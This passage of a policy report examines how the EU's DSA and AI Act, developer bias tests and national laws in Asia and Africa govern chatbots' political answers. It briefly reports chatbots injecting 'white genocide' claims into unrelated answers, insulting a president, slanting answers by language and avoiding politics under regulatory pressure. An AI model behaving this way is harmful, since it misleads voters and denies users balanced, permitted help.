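- **Advertising.** OpenAI must keep a public register of the advertisements in ChatGPT, which began to appear in Europe in August.

Under the law, companies must also consider regional and linguistic differences when they assess risks. A serious assessment would therefore check whether Hungarian and Romanian speakers in Romania get different answers about elections. It is less clear whether OpenAI must repeat the assessment for a new model. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that generative AI changes much faster than older services and that companies have little guidance on how to assess it. Meta AI's answers about Brazilian candidates changed completely within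 two months, so a yearly assessment could miss major changes.

Data access could matter most for measuring influence. Vetted researchers could ask how many people in each country discuss an election with ChatGPT, and in which languages. Population estimates lack this exposure figure. The right to access public data will reveal less because conversations are private.

Experience with other services suggests that access will be slow. Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and applicants withdrew six, according to PPC Land. Companies can also invoke confidentiality and trade secrets. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for breaches, but it took two years to fine the shopping site Temu after designating it.

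### When the duties begin and what they cover

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from the notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet the extra duties. These duties therefore do not apply yet, although ChatGPT's search function already has to follow the DSA's general rules. News reports differed on the deadline, with MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) giving the end of November and PPC Land the end of December.

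The public will wait longer to see OpenAI's first risk assessment. The Commission designated the first group of large services in April 2023, and they published their first assessments 19 months later, in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's would appear around the end of March 2028. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, so voters there would not see the assessment covering that election until almost a year after the vote.

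Nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can yet tell how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI told PYMNTS, for *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, that "ChatGPT search" operates as a search service under the DSA, and its user figures also count only search. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to September 2026, 17% more than the figure behind the designation. There is no equivalent count for people who only chat.

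The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* illustrates the narrow reading. The new duties should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. This reading would exclude the kind of conversation that influenced voters in the Canadian and Polish experiments.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue for a broader reading. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must assess "related systems" as well as the service itself. The chat function could count as a related system. The Commission's statement partly supports this reading, since it names ChatGPT as a whole, describes it as a "hybrid service" and mentions powers to investigate any related system.

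The broader reading also makes more practical sense. The same model can answer with or without searching the web, so under the narrow reading, two users who ask the same question could have different protection. But the Commission has not confirmed that a conversation without a search is covered. This will probably remain unclear until the Commission publishes the full decision or starts an investigation.

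The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform, like a social network. Platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, and The Next Web points out that the classification could have allowed OpenAI to treat its model's answers as someone else's content.

ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to be designated in its own right, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. Other chatbots can come under the same rules if they are part of a designated service, as Grok is part of X. The assessments concern risks within the EU, so Brazilians and Kenyans benefit only from what the published results reveal about the chatbot in general.

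### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems more directly. Three parts of it are relevant to how chatbots influence opinion, and all three are in force.

| Part of the law | Requirement | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | No AI system may use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | February 2025 |
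| Duties for the most capable models | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Transparency | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | August 2026 |

The ban applies only to a technique that seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that gives longer arguments for one side of a pension reform would almost certainly not meet these conditions. A campaign's covert chatbot might, but a prosecutor would have trouble showing that a changed vote significantly harmed the voter.

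The transparency duty requires a chatbot to make clear that it is a machine, which users of ChatGPT already know. The law does not require it to disclose the company or country behind its model, or the instructions it has received. The duty matters more for a chatbot that poses as a person on a messaging app.

Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the mandatory duties for the most capable models. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The Code defines this manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories test their models, set limits on acceptable risk and report to the Commission's AI Office, though the public may see only a summary.

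OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Meta refused, and the initial list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Developers that did not sign must still comply with the AI Act if they offer general-purpose models in the EU, but they have to demonstrate their compliance in some other way.

The Code is better suited to addressing deliberate campaigns than a slight lean in everyday answers. It encourages tests like Google DeepMind's experiments in Britain, the United States and India, but even those were probably all in English. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Politico that the EU's guidance focuses more on existential threats than on fundamental rights, The Next Web reports.

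### What developers publish voluntarily

Some developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, both ask for balance on contested political questions. Outsiders can test a model's answers against these stated intentions, but the documents cannot show whether training achieved them.

System instructions show a developer's intent more directly, because they are part of the model's input. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and began publishing them. Anthropic also publishes the instructions for its Claude apps. Publishing instructions helps only if the published version is complete and current, which users cannot check.

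Developers have also begun to test for political bias. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically charged. It scored the answers on whether the model expressed its own opinions, covered one side better than another, escalated or dismissed the user's view, or refused without good reason. OpenAI began testing in American English and reported early signs that the same kinds of bias appear across regions, but it published no results by language.

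The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so this figure says little about the ones that do. If one reply in 100 were political, the rate among political replies could be as high as 1%:

0.01% ÷ 0.01 = 1%

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides of an issue, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A model scored well if it helped equally with both. Anthropic compared Claude with competitors' models and released the test so that others could run it. The company acknowledged that the test focused on American politics.

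Neither test would detect the language effects that outside researchers have found, such as chatbots describing China's government more favourably when they answer in Chinese. A company could translate its questions cheaply, but translated questions about gun control and Medicaid would reveal little about how a chatbot answers voters in Nigeria. For that, the company would need local reviewers and questions about local issues, and it would have to decide what counts as balanced in each country.

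DeepSeek and Alibaba provide another kind of disclosure by letting anyone download many of their models. Researchers can then test a model without the company's permission and keep an old version for comparison. These tests show how the model answers, but not why, or what the company's own app adds.

### Rules in Asia and Africa

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 law on AI promotes research and lets the government investigate harmful uses, but it sets no fines. India's 2026 labelling rules cover realistic synthetic images, audio and video, but not a chatbot's written answers.

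These laws mostly require that people be told AI was involved. That disclosure would not reveal whether a chatbot answers differently in Korean and English, or in Hindi and Tamil. Brazil's ban on ranking candidates goes further because it regulates the answers themselves.

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024 that calls for AI suited to African languages and cultures. It is guidance for governments and does not bind developers. Kenya and Nigeria have data protection laws, but these regulate how companies handle users' personal information, not what chatbots tell users. The laws might still help researchers collect donated chat histories, as European data protection law has done.

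Smaller countries have more difficulty getting answers from chatbot companies, partly because they have less bargaining power. A company that could lose access to the EU market has a strong reason to answer EU regulators' questions, but a smaller country may have to rely on tests by its own universities and journalists.

### Governments that use oversight to steer answers

Governments can use the power to inspect a chatbot's answers to dictate them. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard required developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a chatbot should refuse, and to ensure that it refused at least 95% of them. It also required at least 500 questions that the chatbot should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system and history, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. The standard uses the methods of a bias audit,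 such as published thresholds and regular tests, to keep answers within limits the government sets.

These rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but they can also affect users elsewhere. If a developer meets the standard by training a model to refuse certain requests, the model also refuses them when someone in Malaysia or Cuba uses it.

Elected governments also put pressure on developers. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. An Indian minister said the answer broke the country's internet rules. The next month, the government told companies to seek permission before releasing unreliable AI models, but it dropped that demand two weeks later. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's answers after it insulted President Erdoğan.

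The same month, President Trump issued an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires US federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models. The order covers only government purchases, but developers sell much the same models everywhere. If a company changed its model to comply, users in Jakarta could get the changed answers too.

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee raised a similar objection to the DSA in a 2025 report, arguing that it exports European censorship. The law does not list permitted opinions, and companies must assess risks to freedom of expression along with other risks. Companies can also challenge the Commission in court, as Amazon and Zalando have done over their designations. Still, the phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague, and a cautious company could respond by making its chatbot avoid politics. Meta AI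 avoided political questions in Brazil in March.

The risk of government abuse is greater when a rule dictates a chatbot's answers than when it requires a company to publish them. A government can still abuse a publication requirement by choosing the questions or punishing companies whose results it dislikes. Independent researchers are a partial safeguard if they can choose their own questions and publish without approval. Companies could also publish government requests to change political answers, as some already do for requests to remove online content.

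Privacy should limit what any of these measures disclose. Chat histories can reveal people's politics, health and religion, and a government that obtained them could identify its critics. Researchers studying exposure usually need only totals by country, language and topic, which are much safer to share.

The table shows what each measure can reveal. Effects on users are the hardest to observe.

| Measure | Developer's intent | Answers given | Exposure of users | Effect on users |
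|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | No | No | No | No |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI | No | No | No | No |
| Behaviour specification | As stated by the company | No | No | No |
| Published system instructions | Partly | No | No | No |
| Developer's political bias test | No | Yes, mainly on American politics | No | No |
| Downloadable model | No | Yes, without the app's filters | No | No |
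| Reports under the AI Act's Code of Practice | Partly, mainly to regulators | Partly, in tests | No | Only if the company runs experiments on people |
| DSA risk assessment and audit | Partly | Partly | Possibly | Estimated by the company |
| DSA access for vetted researchers | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if regulators approve the request | Only when combined with surveys |
| Independent output audit | No | Yes, for the questions asked | No | No |
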